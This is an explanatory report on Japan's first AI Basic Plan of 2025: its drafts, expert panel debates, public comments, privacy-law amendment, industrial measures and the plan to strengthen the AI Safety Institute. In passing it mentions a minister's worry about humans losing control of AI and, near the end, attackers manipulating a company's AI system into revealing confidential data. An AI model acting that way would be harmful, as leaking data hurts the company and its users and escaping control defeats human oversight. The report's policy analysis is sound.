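# The Outline of Japan's First AI Basic Plan (Autumn 2025) and How the Final Plan Changed It

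## How the outline was made and what it contains

The AI Basic Plan is the Japanese government's national strategy for artificial intelligence. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires such a plan, and the Cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. Officials first prepared an outline (*kosshi*), written mostly in short bullet points. They produced a rough draft of it (*tatakidai*) in September and a longer version in November, then wrote the full text of the plan in December. The plan has four policies: using AI, developing it, leading its governance, and adapting society to it. All four were already in the September rough draft under the same names. The measures under them changed between September and December, as did the opening chapter, where the government explains why Japan needs a strategy.

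### The Act and the bodies behind the plan

The AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025, which official texts shorten to "AI Act") came partly into force on 4 June 2025 and fully on 1 September. The Cabinet Office explains on its page about the Act that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about its risks, so the law aims to promote innovation and respond to risk together. Article 18 requires the government to draw up a basic plan, Article 13 provides for national guidelines, and Article 16 provides for state investigations. In *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policy*, a set of slides from his time as the responsible minister, Minoru Kiuchi (2025) presented these as parts of one design, with a central body overseeing AI policy across the ministries.

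The AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the Prime Minister as chair and every other minister, finalizes the draft plan before the Cabinet votes and then tracks how far the ministries have carried it out. An expert panel of researchers, lawyers and company executives advises it. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel (First Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2025), sixteen members attended the panel's first meeting and elected Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, as chair.

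| Date (2025) | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 September | The Act comes fully into force; the Headquarters comes into being |
| 12 September | The Headquarters meets for the first time, under Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, and discusses the September rough draft |
| 19 September | The expert panel holds its first meeting |
| 4 November | The panel holds its second meeting |
| November | The Headquarters holds its second meeting, under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, and discusses the November outline |
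| 21–27 November | The public comments on the outline |
| 5 December | The panel discusses the early-December draft, the first full text |
| 19 December | The Headquarters approves the final plan |
| 23 December | The Cabinet adopts it |

The work went quickly. The Headquarters' first meeting lasted twenty minutes and its third lasted ten. The panel met three times before adoption, for less than six hours in total.

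### Four chapters, three principles, four policies

Every version has the same four chapters. Chapter 1 sets the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The official English translation, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), renders the Japanese phrase as "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Chapter 2 sets out the principles and policies. Chapter 3, by far the longest, lists the measures under each policy and, from November onwards, the ministries responsible for them. Chapter 4 covers oversight, revision (every year for now) and how the plan fits with other national plans.

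The outline sets out three principles. First, the government is to promote innovation and deal with risk at the same time, following the "human-centred AI society" principles it adopted in 2019. Second, it is to be agile, with a continuous cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. Third, it is to combine domestic and foreign policy so that Japan becomes a meeting point for AI developed in many countries.

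Each policy has a short slogan. "Adopt AI" means spreading AI through government, local authorities and industry, and sharing the data this requires. "Create AI" covers research, models, computing power and "Trustworthy AI", the plan's term for the reliable AI that Japan wants to build, use and export. "Enhance AI trustworthiness" covers governance, including international rules. Its aim is "appropriateness" (*tekiseisei*), the Japanese texts' term for AI that is transparent, fair and safe. "Collaborate with AI" covers jobs, education, legal liability and the "human capabilities" that people will need.

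The third policy includes a measure to strengthen the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the state body that evaluates AI systems. The September text, the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the AI Basic Plan (Rough Draft)*, lists this measure fourth of five items under a heading about building a trustworthy AI ecosystem. The Cabinet Office's *AI Basic Plan (Draft): Overview*, a summary of the final plan, lists it in the same place.

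### The diagnosis

Officials began the September rough draft from two shortfalls: Japan had not made enough use of AI, and it invested very little in AI for an economy of its size. Newspapers supplied numbers for the first. Asia News Network's *Japanese government's AI Basic Plan to promote use of AI* (2025) put usage in the previous year at around 20% of individuals and 50% of companies. These appear to be loose roundings of the figures in the Cabinet Office's summary slides for the rough draft (2025), which are 26.7% and 55.2%. The slides draw on the government's annual white paper on information and communications:

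| | Individuals, 2023 | Individuals, 2024 | Companies, 2023 | Companies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 26.7% | 46.8% | 55.2% |
| Germany | 34.6% | 59.2% | 72.7% | 90.3% |
| United States | 46.3% | 68.8% | 84.7% | 90.6% |
| China | 56.3% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 95.8% |

The figures for individuals count everyone who has ever used a generative AI service, so regular use must have been lower. The company figures count firms that use generative AI in their work. The share of Japanese individuals who had used generative AI nearly tripled in a year, but the gap with the United States still grew from 37 to 42 percentage points. Among companies, Japan slightly narrowed its gap with the United States, but its share grew much more slowly than Germany's.

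The slides take their investment figures from Stanford University's AI Index. Private AI investment in Japan was about $0.9 billion in 2024, compared with $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Officials called Japanese investment stagnant, although it had risen from about $0.7 billion the year before. Japan still fell from 12th place to 14th, and the United Arab Emirates, just behind it in 2023, overtook it with $1.8 billion.

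The remedy is to use AI first and develop it from there. The drafters argue that basic research in AI lies close to practical use. If the whole of society starts using AI, problems will come up, developers will build technology to solve them, and the better technology will attract more use. The drafters say Japan can join in late because the terms of competition are changing and because it has good data. The rough draft gives little more explanation of why the moment is favourable. The Cabinet Office's early-December *AI Basic Plan (Draft)* (2025) adds that value now comes from turning AI into concrete products and services rather than from the sums spent on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. The final plan softens "rather than" to "more than". No version cites figures for this shift.

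Some panel members backed this part of the argument. Ren Ito, co-founder of the AI company Sakana AI, told the panel's first meeting that developers no longer needed hundreds of billions of yen to enter the field and that Japan could build some of its own foundation models for less. Masaya Mori, an AI executive at the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, pointed to the engineering data and skilled workers' know-how in Japanese manufacturing, which the big American companies had not organised either.

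The step from use to development is the less certain one, because people can use American services every day without any Japanese developer learning from it. The cycle works only if experience gained at work becomes data that reaches AI developers in Japan, so every version calls for both more use and more sharing of data across organisations.

### How the opening chapter changed

The November text, the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the AI Basic Plan (Draft)*, came after the change of prime minister and uses the new government's economic terms. AI strategy is now the core of "crisis management investment" and "growth investment". Kimi Onoda, the new minister for AI, told the panel on 4 November that drawing public and private money into trustworthy AI, and making an industry of it, was the crisis management investment that the Takaichi government was promoting. She also called it a pillar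 of the growth strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel (Second Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2025). The change ties AI to the new government's spending programme. The September draft had presented AI mainly as an answer to population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages, and the November text keeps that argument too.

Other additions in November match panel members' requests. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo had asked in September for the dignity of each individual and for the word "trustworthy" in the statement of the goal. Both now appear in the opening chapter. Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo support centre for the Global Partnership on AI, had pressed at both meetings for dependence on AI to count as a risk, and "excessive dependence" was added to the list of risks. She had also named emotional manipulation and effects on mental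 health, but neither appears in any version.

The drafters described Japan's opportunity as a *hanten kōsei*, a counteroffensive, and kept the phrase despite objections from the panel. Ema warned on 4 November that foreigners might misread it, and Harayama thought it cast Japan as a country trying to catch up when countries of the Global South were looking to it as a model. The final plan made the heading above the phrase more insistent, declaring that the time for the counteroffensive is now. However, the sentence about catching up was removed in early December, and the official English version translates the phrase as "strategic offensive".

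The last changes came between 5 and 19 December. The final Japanese text, the Cabinet Office's *AI Basic Plan (Draft)* of 19 December, adds a subtitle, "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI". It also describes Japan's position more bleakly. The early-December draft said that Japan trailed the major countries in investment, while the final text says that it trails "even some countries with smaller economic scale", in the words of the English translation, and that the gap is widening each year. The ranking in the September slides supports this, so the drafters had the evidence from the start but used it only at the end.

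Copyright was added to the list of risks at the same stage. Earlier versions list infringement of "privacy and property rights", and the final one has "copyright and other property rights". The English translation has "intellectual property" here and omits job losses and economic insecurity, which every Japanese version includes.

### What ministers and experts made of it

Most ministers used the first Headquarters meeting to describe their own ministries' AI projects, but Seiichiro Murakami, the Minister for Internal Affairs, talked about how to make the plan. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Headquarters (First Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2025), he said that AI was advancing extremely fast and that people were warning about its military use abroad and about humans losing control of it. He wanted the government to study other countries' strategies thoroughly and gather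 people with deep expertise to work on Japan's. Ishiba then told Kiuchi to start drafting the plan based on the four policies.

Murakami got an expert panel, which the government had already scheduled, but little of the deep study Murakami had sought. On 4 November the panel agreed to set up six working groups, which Matsuo had proposed with the period after the plan's adoption in mind. No version of the opening chapter lists loss of control among the risks.

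The panel's longest argument about the plan as a whole was over numerical targets. Mori wanted them, and suggested, for example, that 90% of working documents should be AI-readable within two years. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, asked for targets on safety as well as use. Ema feared that a target for usage alone would make adoption an end in itself, and suggested counting shared examples of good use. The lawyer Atsushi Okada added that figures soon become outdated in such a fast-moving field, but he still wanted clear timelines and responsible bodies. By 5 December the panel leaned towards waiting. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, also a lawyer, said that numbers without a basis would damage the policy's credibility, and Matsuo agreed that haste would be a mistake, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel (Third Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2025). The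 final plan accordingly promises "appropriate benchmarks" and monitoring but sets no national target for use or investment.

Matsuo praised the early-December draft as compact and clear, and the panel left the final wording to him. The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Headquarters (Third Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2025) records that when the Headquarters approved the draft on 19 December, Takaichi told Onoda to expand it by the following summer with investment targets and a roadmap. This led to the second plan of July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Second AI Basic Plan (Draft): Overview* keeps the same policy headings.

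### The public consultation

The public had one week in November to comment on the outline. The Prime Minister's Office's *Results of the Call for Comments on the AI Basic Plan Outline* (2025) reports 603 comments, 171 from organisations and 432 from individuals. Nearly half were about the measures in Chapter 3, and another 149 were about the opening chapter. One commenter warned that the easiest country for AI must not become the country that cares least about copyright.

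The Japan Association of New Economy, a business association headed by Mickey Mikitani, found the outline too calm. Its *Submission of Comments* of 27 November 2025 asked the government to admit that Japan was losing in cloud computing and would probably lose in AI too if nothing changed. The final plan mostly adopts this more urgent tone, describing Japan as falling further behind smaller economies and other countries as making an "all-out effort", but it does not admit that Japan is losing in cloud computing.

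The association said that parts of the plan were not concrete enough. It also complained that the word "consideration" was ambiguous in the separate outline of the Article 13 guidelines. In its full comments in Japanese (2025), the association asks what data companies and the state would share and why, where the data would be stored, and who would have access to it. The final plan adds protection against leaks of trade secrets but does not answer these questions. The drafters also did not take up the request to name, as candidates for reform, the laws that reserve legal and medical services for licensed professionals.

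In its comments on the two outlines (2025), the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association called the basic policies unbalanced, with too much weight on AI use and development, and asked that they include the protection of intellectual property. The drafters listed copyright as a risk in Chapter 1 but left it out of the policies in Chapter 2.

Both associations protested that the consultation was too short, and the publishers doubted whether the government meant to respect public opinion at all. The government replied that it had set the period to fit its aim of finishing the plan within the year. That deadline explains the haste in 2025, but short consultations continued after it had passed. In June 2026 the New Economy association complained again, in its *Comments on the AI Basic Plan (Draft)* (2026), that it had had less than a week to respond.

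## Using AI and developing AI in Japan

The first policy, on using AI, starts with the government. Under the September rough draft, ministries were to use AI themselves before urging companies and the public to do so. The draft cited an old saying, *kai yori hajimeyo*, which roughly means that anyone with a large plan should begin with what is closest to hand. It also expressed hope that careful government purchasing would make AI in Japan more reliable and transparent in general. It did not explain how, but suppliers that meet the government's requirements would presumably sell the same products to other customers.

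### Government AI

The main tool was "Government AI", a shared AI platform for public offices. The November outline put the Digital Agency in charge of it and assigned the Ministry of Internal Affairs to help local authorities. In September, the stated purpose of AI was to streamline officials' work, and the November outline added the aim of improving the quality of that work.

None of this committed ministries to anything an outsider could check. Such a commitment first appeared between 5 and 19 December. Under the final plan, the government is to give staff at ministry headquarters access to generative AI "promptly", and later extend the benefits to everyone in central government, including regional branches. It must also introduce a system that encourages managers and senior officials to use AI first.

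The government acted on this quickly. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that the platform, now named GENAI, covered 180,000 government employees by July 2026, mainly in central ministries. It gives no figures on how often they use it or how much work it saves. The government next plans to add AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) and models developed in Japan, and to release GENAI as open-source software so that local authorities can adopt it. For the country as a whole, the second plan acknowledges that Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use by 2025, though that is too early to show any effect of the first plan.

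### From hospitals to defence

Outside government, the plan targets fields that have labour shortages or affect safety. The September list includes health care, nursing care, finance, education, disaster prevention, the environment, farming and fisheries, food, construction and shipbuilding. Public transport and firefighting were added in November, and logistics and the rest of manufacturing in the final plan. The list included small companies from the start, and the early-December draft names a subsidy programme for them.

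Defence and policing have separate entries. The Ministry of Defence is to promote AI for the "fundamental reinforcement" of defence capabilities, and the National Police Agency is to use it to make police work more advanced. These entries hardly changed from September to December. They name no systems or uses and set no limits. The second plan goes a little further, referring to defence methods that make "maximum use of data and AI" and including police work among the fields where the government will actively introduce AI agents.

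### Existing rules and the licensed professions

The September rough draft calls for a review of existing rules on the assumption that people will use AI. The November version puts the Cabinet Office's regulatory reform staff in charge, and the early December version adds that the government will listen to the public during the review. No version specifies which rules hinder the use of AI.

The Japan Association of New Economy wanted the plan to name the laws on licensed professions. In its comments on the November outline, it gave the example of Article 72 of the Attorneys Act, which bars non-lawyers from handling legal business. According to the association, the Ministry of Justice took the view in August 2025 that this rule might prohibit even a fairly simple AI service that would answer users' questions by summarising relevant articles about labour issues. The association feared that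 such readings would discourage Japanese companies from building AI services at all.

The final wording does not help such a company, because it commits the government only to inspecting and reviewing "existing regulations and systems". The ministry's interpretation therefore still applies. Medicine is at least on the list of fields where the government promotes AI, but legal services are missing from it in every version, including the second plan.

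The licensing laws also protect clients and patients from unqualified advice, and the promise to listen to the public gives people a chance to raise that concern. The second plan sets up a stronger process, with a reform team in the Cabinet Secretariat and a "fundamental" review of laws and guidelines on AI, but the measure still does not name the licensing laws.

### Sharing data

In September, the only data platform was under the second policy and was meant to create and supply datasets for AI developers. The November outline adds two data measures to the first policy. The government is to make its own data machine-readable, so that software can process it directly, and to build platforms that link data across organisations. These platforms are to cover medicine, education, farming, construction, and the industries and research fields where Japan is strong.

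The outline asked only for attention to data security. The final plan requires the government to ensure it, but leaves the New Economy association's questions about shared data unanswered. The association had also asked for finance to be one of the named fields, because an earlier government policy on data had made it a priority, but the final list does not include it. The final plan also names no technique for protecting shared data, although the association had suggested confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a computer processes it.

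A law that the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed in July 2026 resolves some of these questions for government data. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's overview of the bill, a company can ask the responsible minister to certify a business plan. Once certified, the company can request the government data it needs. Officials check during certification whether the project complies with privacy law. Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) gives map data for self-driving vehicles as an example.

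Data sharing between companies remains less settled. The second plan describes the technology in more detail, including common standards and support for Japanese platform operators. It also proposes that organisations start using workplace data before they have fully organised it. But these measures do not specify who would store a company's data or decide who can see it.

### The personal information law

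The most concrete legal measure under the first policy was an amendment to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. In the September draft, the government was to reconsider when developers need people's consent for AI development that counts as making statistics, and to find better ways of enforcing the rules.

The idea predated the AI plan. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the state's privacy regulator, had been reviewing the law since November 2023, and a Cabinet decision of June 2025 had already called for an early bill, as the Commission notes in its amendment policy of 9 January 2026. The AI plan mainly added urgency. Its early December text stated that the new consent rules should make AI development easier and set the aim of submitting a bill soon. In February 2026 the privacy lawyer Yoichiro Itakura (2026) told a seminar that he expected the bill around May.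 The government submitted it on 7 April, and the Diet passed it on 10 July.

The amendment creates an exemption from consent for "making statistics and the like". The reasoning is that a developer who looks for patterns across a very large number of records does not need to learn anything about a particular person. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (2026), in *Personal Information Protection Act News No. 22*, breaks the definition into five conditions:

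1. The work starts from a large body of information.
2. It extracts, classifies, compares or otherwise analyses elements of that information.
3. It produces information about trends or characteristics.
4. The result is not information about individuals.
5. The Commission's rules recognise the activity as unlikely to harm people's rights.

The government confirmed in the Diet that AI development can qualify, but Watanabe stresses that this does not make every stage of it exempt. He asks whether the output leads back to a particular person, and sorts some typical systems accordingly:

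| AI system | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| A general model that learns broad patterns from large amounts of data | Possibly |
| A system that estimates a person's health risks and shows them the result | Doubtful; needs careful examination |
| A system that scores individual job applicants | Generally not |
| A system that infers someone's politics, medical history or creditworthiness | No, or only at high legal risk |

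The exemption works in two ways. A developer can collect sensitive information, such as medical histories or beliefs, that is already public. An organisation can also pass personal data, public or not, to a developer if both sides publish their names and what they plan to do, and put their agreement in writing. The recipient can use the data only for the published purpose and, in general, cannot pass it on.

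The second route caused the main dispute. The government accepted, when questioned in the Diet, that even unpublished medical histories with names attached could be shared without consent. Opposition members of the upper house tried to exclude sensitive information but lost the vote in committee. The government argued that much of the data is unstructured text, so requiring hospitals to remove all names beforehand would be too heavy a burden. It added that handing over names would be illegal where they were clearly unnecessary and easy to delete, and that the detailed rules would steer organisations towards removing or disguising identities before training. Patients' protection will therefore depend heavily on those rules.

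The September text's second task, enforcement, led to a new financial penalty. A company that breaks the conditions must pay roughly what it gained from the violation. The penalty applies only if the case affects more than 1,000 people and the company failed to take reasonable care. Jiji Press reports that the penalty was limited because businesses feared broader penalties would discourage legitimate uses of data. Critics in the Diet thought the system was too weak, partly because it does not cover poor data security. The government called it a "small start" and promised to review it. Repeat offenders pay more, but a first offender loses only its gains, so the penalty will do little to deter violations unless the Commission catches most of them.

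The amendment also closes off one source of training data. A contractor that processes a client's personal data now has a direct legal duty not to use it beyond the contracted work. According to Watanabe, training a general AI model on such data would break this duty. He describes the whole reform as relaxing some controls while strengthening others.

Some of the penalty provisions take effect on 17 January 2027. The Cabinet must set a start date no later than 16 July 2028 for the exemption and most of the other provisions. The e-Gov Data Portal (2026) lists a Commission document from late August that was still a draft overview of the matters that cabinet orders and rules will settle.

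### Developing AI, from chips to applications

The second policy covers the "AI ecosystem". An application, such as a program that controls a warehouse robot, often runs on a foundation model. Developers train the model on large amounts of data, using specialised chips in data centres that need electricity and fast networks. The drafters wanted Japan to develop all these layers and combine them.

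| Layer | September rough draft | Added in November | Added in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and networks | High-performance AI chips; joint planning of power and communications; all-optical networks | Stronger supply chains | More domestic production capacity |
| Computing | Data centres; a successor to the supercomputer Fugaku | Cloud services | Securing computing power for AI research |
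| Data | Datasets that combine text, images and sound; better Japanese-language data | Sharing platforms, under the first policy | Protection of trade secrets |
| Foundation models | Models suited to Japanese culture and customs; open models | Energy-efficient models | Models for the life sciences and materials |
| Applications | Robots, scientific research, drug discovery | Self-driving vehicles; new business models in manufacturing, finance and farming | Space and the oceans |

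One reason for this breadth is economic. Japan pays other countries more for digital services than it earns from them, and the drafters wanted to reduce this "digital deficit". The other reason is security. The drafters wanted Japan to be able to manage if a foreign supplier cut it off, which they called "autonomy", and to make things that other countries cannot do without, which they called "indispensability".

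The versions of the plan give priority to a few areas. Physical AI, which acts through robots and other machines, suits Japan, which has a broad industrial base and too few workers. The September text proposes that the state itself create demand for AI robots. The final plan describes physical AI more fully, including self-driving vehicles, factory management and robots that work alongside people. Its official English translation wrongly lists services that combine models and apps as an example of physical AI, while the Japanese text treats them as a separate area. Another area, "AI for Science", means using AI throughout research, from foundation models to, in the December versions, automated experiments.

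The case for Japanese foundation models rests on national sovereignty, security, and the country's language and culture. None of the 2025 versions offers evidence that foreign models serve Japanese users badly. The New Economy association doubted that Japan could compete in all areas of basic AI technology, and noted that it had no global IT service of its own. It recommended adapting existing AI and combining it with industries where Japan already leads, such as robotics, materials and medical devices. But the same comments also contain a good argument for domestic models. The association warned that if people come to rely on AI agents when choosing what to buy, the companies behind those agents will shape what consumers know and want. It said that leaving that role to foreign technology would put Japan's "cultural sovereignty" at risk.

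The drafters kept both approaches, retaining the foundation models and giving more space to physical AI. In early December they added that Japan should do its own research instead of relying entirely on other countries. The final plan extends this goal from researching and developing AI to operating it, meaning that Japan could keep its systems running without depending on others.

### Paying for it

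The September text calls for faster construction of AI infrastructure but hardly discusses how to finance it. In November the drafters turned to tax measures and the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, under which the state supports the supply of critical goods. The New Economy association wanted AI-specific tax breaks, including a much higher credit for research and permission to write off more than the purchase price of AI software. In December the drafters mentioned research tax incentives and policies for small companies, but no new tax break for AI. The final plan adds the aim of "actively attracting private investment".

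The largest commitment came in 2026. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Charlene Chen, 2026) reports that the government will provide up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years for a Japanese foundation model. A consortium under the technology group SoftBank will develop it. The first payment is 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026, and later payments depend on progress. *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (CNA, 2026) identifies the consortium as Noetra and reports that the government aims to have 10 million AI-equipped robots at work in more than a dozen sectors by 2040.

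Spread evenly over five years, this money would come to about $1.2 billion a year, which is more than all private AI investment in Japan in 2024 but only about 1% of the American figure for that year. Japan is therefore unlikely to match the leading American companies in general-purpose models with this money alone, and a model for robots and factories is a more realistic goal. The second plan includes a similar project. Under the November outline, the economy ministry was responsible for energy-efficient foundation models. Its task is now to promote models that handle several kinds of data and serve as a basis for physical AI.

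### "AI sovereignty"

The second plan gathers these aims under the term "AI Sovereignty". The government wants to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company", partly by running several models side by side, but it does not plan to use only Japanese AI. It calls this sovereignty "open" and intends to cooperate with like-minded countries across the whole supply chain, "from minerals to software". The demand for autonomy is strongest in government, defence and critical infrastructure. The plan's example is GENAI, where officials are supposed to be able to choose among models from different suppliers.

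The Noetra project fits this definition if its model becomes one good option among several. If ministries came to rely on the model because the state had paid for it, they would depend on a domestic company instead of foreign ones.

The second plan also places more weight on "vertical AI", meaning systems for a single field that combine its data, models and applications. Shipyards and materials companies are among the first candidates because much of their skilled workers' knowledge has never been written down. The government expects vertical AI to capture this knowledge as data, which developers can use to build physical AI. This explains how use leads to development more specifically than the 2025 texts do, and is close to what the New Economy association recommended. The approach also involves companies recording some of their most valuable know-how, which makes the open questions about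 storage and access more pressing.

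## Leading governance and strengthening the AI Safety Institute

The third policy concerns the rules and checks that are supposed to make AI trustworthy, most of them voluntary. The drafters wanted to apply the plan's agile cycle to governance. The September rough draft only names the cycle, while the November outline describes how it should work:

1. The government sets out its expectations in national guidelines under Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act.
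2. Companies and the public act on them voluntarily.
3. AISI carries out technical evaluations of AI models.
4. The government uses these evaluations, and its own investigations under Article 16, to find out what risks AI poses in practice.
5. It then takes "necessary measures".

None of the 2025 versions defines the "necessary measures". What they can include depends on the Act.

### What the government can do to a company

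The Act covers every business that develops AI, supplies it or uses it in its work. Article 7 requires them to try to use AI actively and to cooperate with government policy. Under Article 16, the government can study AI and its effects and then give companies and others guidance, advice and information, or take other necessary measures. But as Keita Nakayama (2025) points out in *Trends and Essential Issues in Japan's Science and Technology Law and Policy on AI*, the Act contains no penalties.

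If a company refuses to answer questions, officials can press it to change its conduct and presumably warn the public about its product, but they cannot fine it under this Act. Other laws still apply. According to the minutes of the AI Strategy Headquarters meeting on 19 December, Jiro Akama, chair of the National Public Safety Commission, said police had already handled cases of people using AI to write malicious programs.

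The upper house committee that examined the bill attached a resolution asking the government to protect trade secrets and avoid placing excessive burdens on companies. The committee also asked the government to consider binding rules, stricter for greater risks, if new dangers emerge that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle.

Nakayama sees a disadvantage in this light approach. Companies that do not know the legal limits or what precautions to take may hold back from new projects. Guidelines under Article 13 could reduce that uncertainty.

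### The guideline of December 2025

The Headquarters approved the guideline on 19 December 2025, at the same meeting where it approved the final plan. The guideline's full title is *Guidelines on Ensuring Appropriateness in Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology*. In November, the public sent 352 comments on the guideline's outline, mainly about false information and intellectual property. The public could then comment on the full draft from 5 to 11 December.

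Expert panel members doubted that the guideline would change much by itself. According to the minutes of the panel's December meeting, Naoto Ikegai wanted the government to monitor whether companies followed it, connect it to public purchasing and clarify how it related to Article 16. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC expected companies to ask what would count as appropriate enough and what they would have to change. Naganuma also wanted companies to benefit from showing they met the standard, and suggested collecting examples of good practice as well as reports of accidents. Akiko Murakami, the director of AISI, warned that the guideline would remain empty theory without concrete measures.

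The same objection applies to the plan's measures against misuse. From September, the plan called for the police to get better at handling AI-related cyberattacks and fraud, and for ministries to support technology for recognising AI-generated content. The early-December draft named deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) as a problem and gave digital watermarks as an example of the technology. But the promised response to deepfakes is to investigate them and deal with the risks "appropriately". The text names the responsible ministries but doesn't say what they will do to stop deepfakes or help victims.

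A voluntary guideline cannot fill this gap, because fraudsters will ignore it. It can help companies that want to behave responsibly, and it could have force in public purchasing, where the government can refuse to buy products that don't follow it. The Digital Agency told the panel that it was revising its May 2025 guideline on buying and using AI and would take the members' points on procurement into account.

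Some of the more concrete work on misuse was happening outside the plan. In September 2025, ministries had agreed a timetable for protecting young people online, and their work included tackling sexual deepfakes of children. The lawyer Atsushi Okada wanted the government to go further and explain what existing law could do about other kinds of deepfakes and where it fell short.

### AISI in late 2025

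Japan founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024, three months after the international AI Safety Summit in Britain. AISI's secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research or technical institutions take part in AISI's work, according to AISI Japan's *Overview of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and Results for 2024–25* (2026). Murakami, AISI's first director, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo Holdings.

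AISI advises the government, develops methods for testing AI, collects information and works with similar institutes abroad, but it is not a regulator. *AISI's Activities (Fiscal 2025)* describes two main guides. One explains what to look for when evaluating an AI system, and AISI expanded it to cover systems that handle images and sound as well as text. The other explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. After trying this method on a prototype, AISI added more detailed instructions. It also released an open-source testing tool with datasets so that companies could check their own systems.

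A Cabinet Office comparison of the institutes shows how small AISI was next to its British counterpart:

| | Japan's AISI | The UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people with other posts | Over 200, of whom 90 are specialists; target of 300 |
| Budget | 380 million yen (supplementary budget, fiscal 2024) | £100 million at the start (about 20 billion yen) |
| Parent body | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Science ministry |

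The British budget figure is more than fifty times the Japanese one, although the two may not cover the same period. The UK's AI Security Institute has also hired people from Google and OpenAI, and it tests leading models itself. In one study on its website, it found that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Japan's AISI had put more of its effort into helping others test AI.

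### One measure in four texts

Every version promises a "fundamental" strengthening of AISI, but the job and the means of doing it changed within three months.

| Text | What the government promised | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| September rough draft | To strengthen AISI and build a function for evaluating the appropriateness of AI models | – |
| November outline | To evaluate appropriateness that goes beyond safety | A wider task; the Cabinet Office in charge |
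| Early-December draft | To carry out these evaluations and security measures, with AISI at the core | Security; an effort by the whole government |
| Final plan | The same, with about twice the staff "at once" | A staffing target; the UK institute as benchmark |

The November change matters because a model can be safe in the narrow sense and still be unfair or opaque. For example, it might refuse to explain how to make a weapon but rank job applicants by criteria that nobody can examine. Testing for unfairness and opacity takes different data and skills from testing for dangerous abilities. On 5 December, Ren Ito of Sakana AI supported a broader role for AISI, but warned against giving it every task and asked for a basic discussion of which functions it should have.

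Security added to the work. Masaya Mori told the same meeting that AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more frequent, and that the Japanese language no longer protected Japan from them.

Until then, the drafters had expanded AISI's task without promising more staff. Murakami said on 5 December that it had too little staff and money compared with institutes abroad, and spoke of doubling as the goal. Five days later, governing Liberal Democratic Party politicians discussed a new draft. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reports that this version would "immediately" double the staff. The final plan kept the target, with a footnote citing the British staff and budget figures.

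Doubling AISI's staff would bring it to about 60 people, less than a third of the British number. When the Headquarters approved the plan on 19 December, Prime Minister Takaichi set a higher goal of 200 staff, "on a par with Britain". She told Onoda and the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, to bring in people from every ministry, from industry and from universities, but gave no deadline. The plan sets no budget for AISI, although its footnote suggests a comparison with British spending.

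A week later, AISI published *AISI Recruitment and Secondment Guide* (2025), which invites people to join permanently or on secondment from their employers. Secondments bring in expertise quickly, but the institute can lose it when people return to their old jobs.

The panel also disagreed about whether AISI was enough. Yoshihiro Kawahara of the University of Tokyo wanted a separate expert body inside government to monitor AI policy and act as a think tank. Murakami opposed creating new organisations while skilled people were scarce, and preferred to define AISI's role clearly and improve cooperation between ministries. The final plan creates no separate body.

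### The government's own use of AI, and cyberattacks

In November, the drafters added a requirement that officials who use AI keep the reasons for their decisions clear and that the government be able to account for those decisions to the public. The Article 13 guidelines were now to cover the public sector's use of AI as well as companies'. These changes closed a gap, since the first policy pushes ministries to adopt AI quickly. But the plan gives citizens no new right to an explanation and does not say who will check that officials can provide one.

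In early December, the drafters described the safety of AI systems and attacks carried out with AI as new cybersecurity problems. They promised "appropriate measures", including new staff or structures, and added the use of AI to defend against attacks in various fields. AISI's testing guides help mainly with the first problem, where an attacker may, for example, manipulate a company's AI system into revealing confidential data. When attackers use AI to break into ordinary software, ministries and companies also need to find and repair weaknesses in their existing computer systems.

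### Rules beyond Japan

Japan's main international project is the Hiroshima AI Process, which it proposed in May 2023 during its presidency of the G7 group of advanced economies. According to AISI Japan's *About the AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2026), the process began with talks on rules for generative AI and led to an agreed policy framework in December 2023. A "Friends Group" of supporting countries followed in May 2024. Since early 2025, AI companies have been able to report publicly on how they manage risks through a system run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Nineteen companies had joined by late May 2025. Naganuma noted that the drafters had built elements of this system into the December guideline.

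The process is voluntary, like Japan's domestic approach. This makes it easier for countries with very different laws to join, but gives the process little influence over companies that don't take part. A foreign ministry official told the panel that diplomatic talks on AI often ended in strings of adjectives whose meaning was unclear. The official also saw an opportunity for Japan, because Europe and the United States held very different positions and many Global South countries had only begun to form theirs. In November 2025, the ministry appointed an AI policy officer at every embassy to follow those debates.

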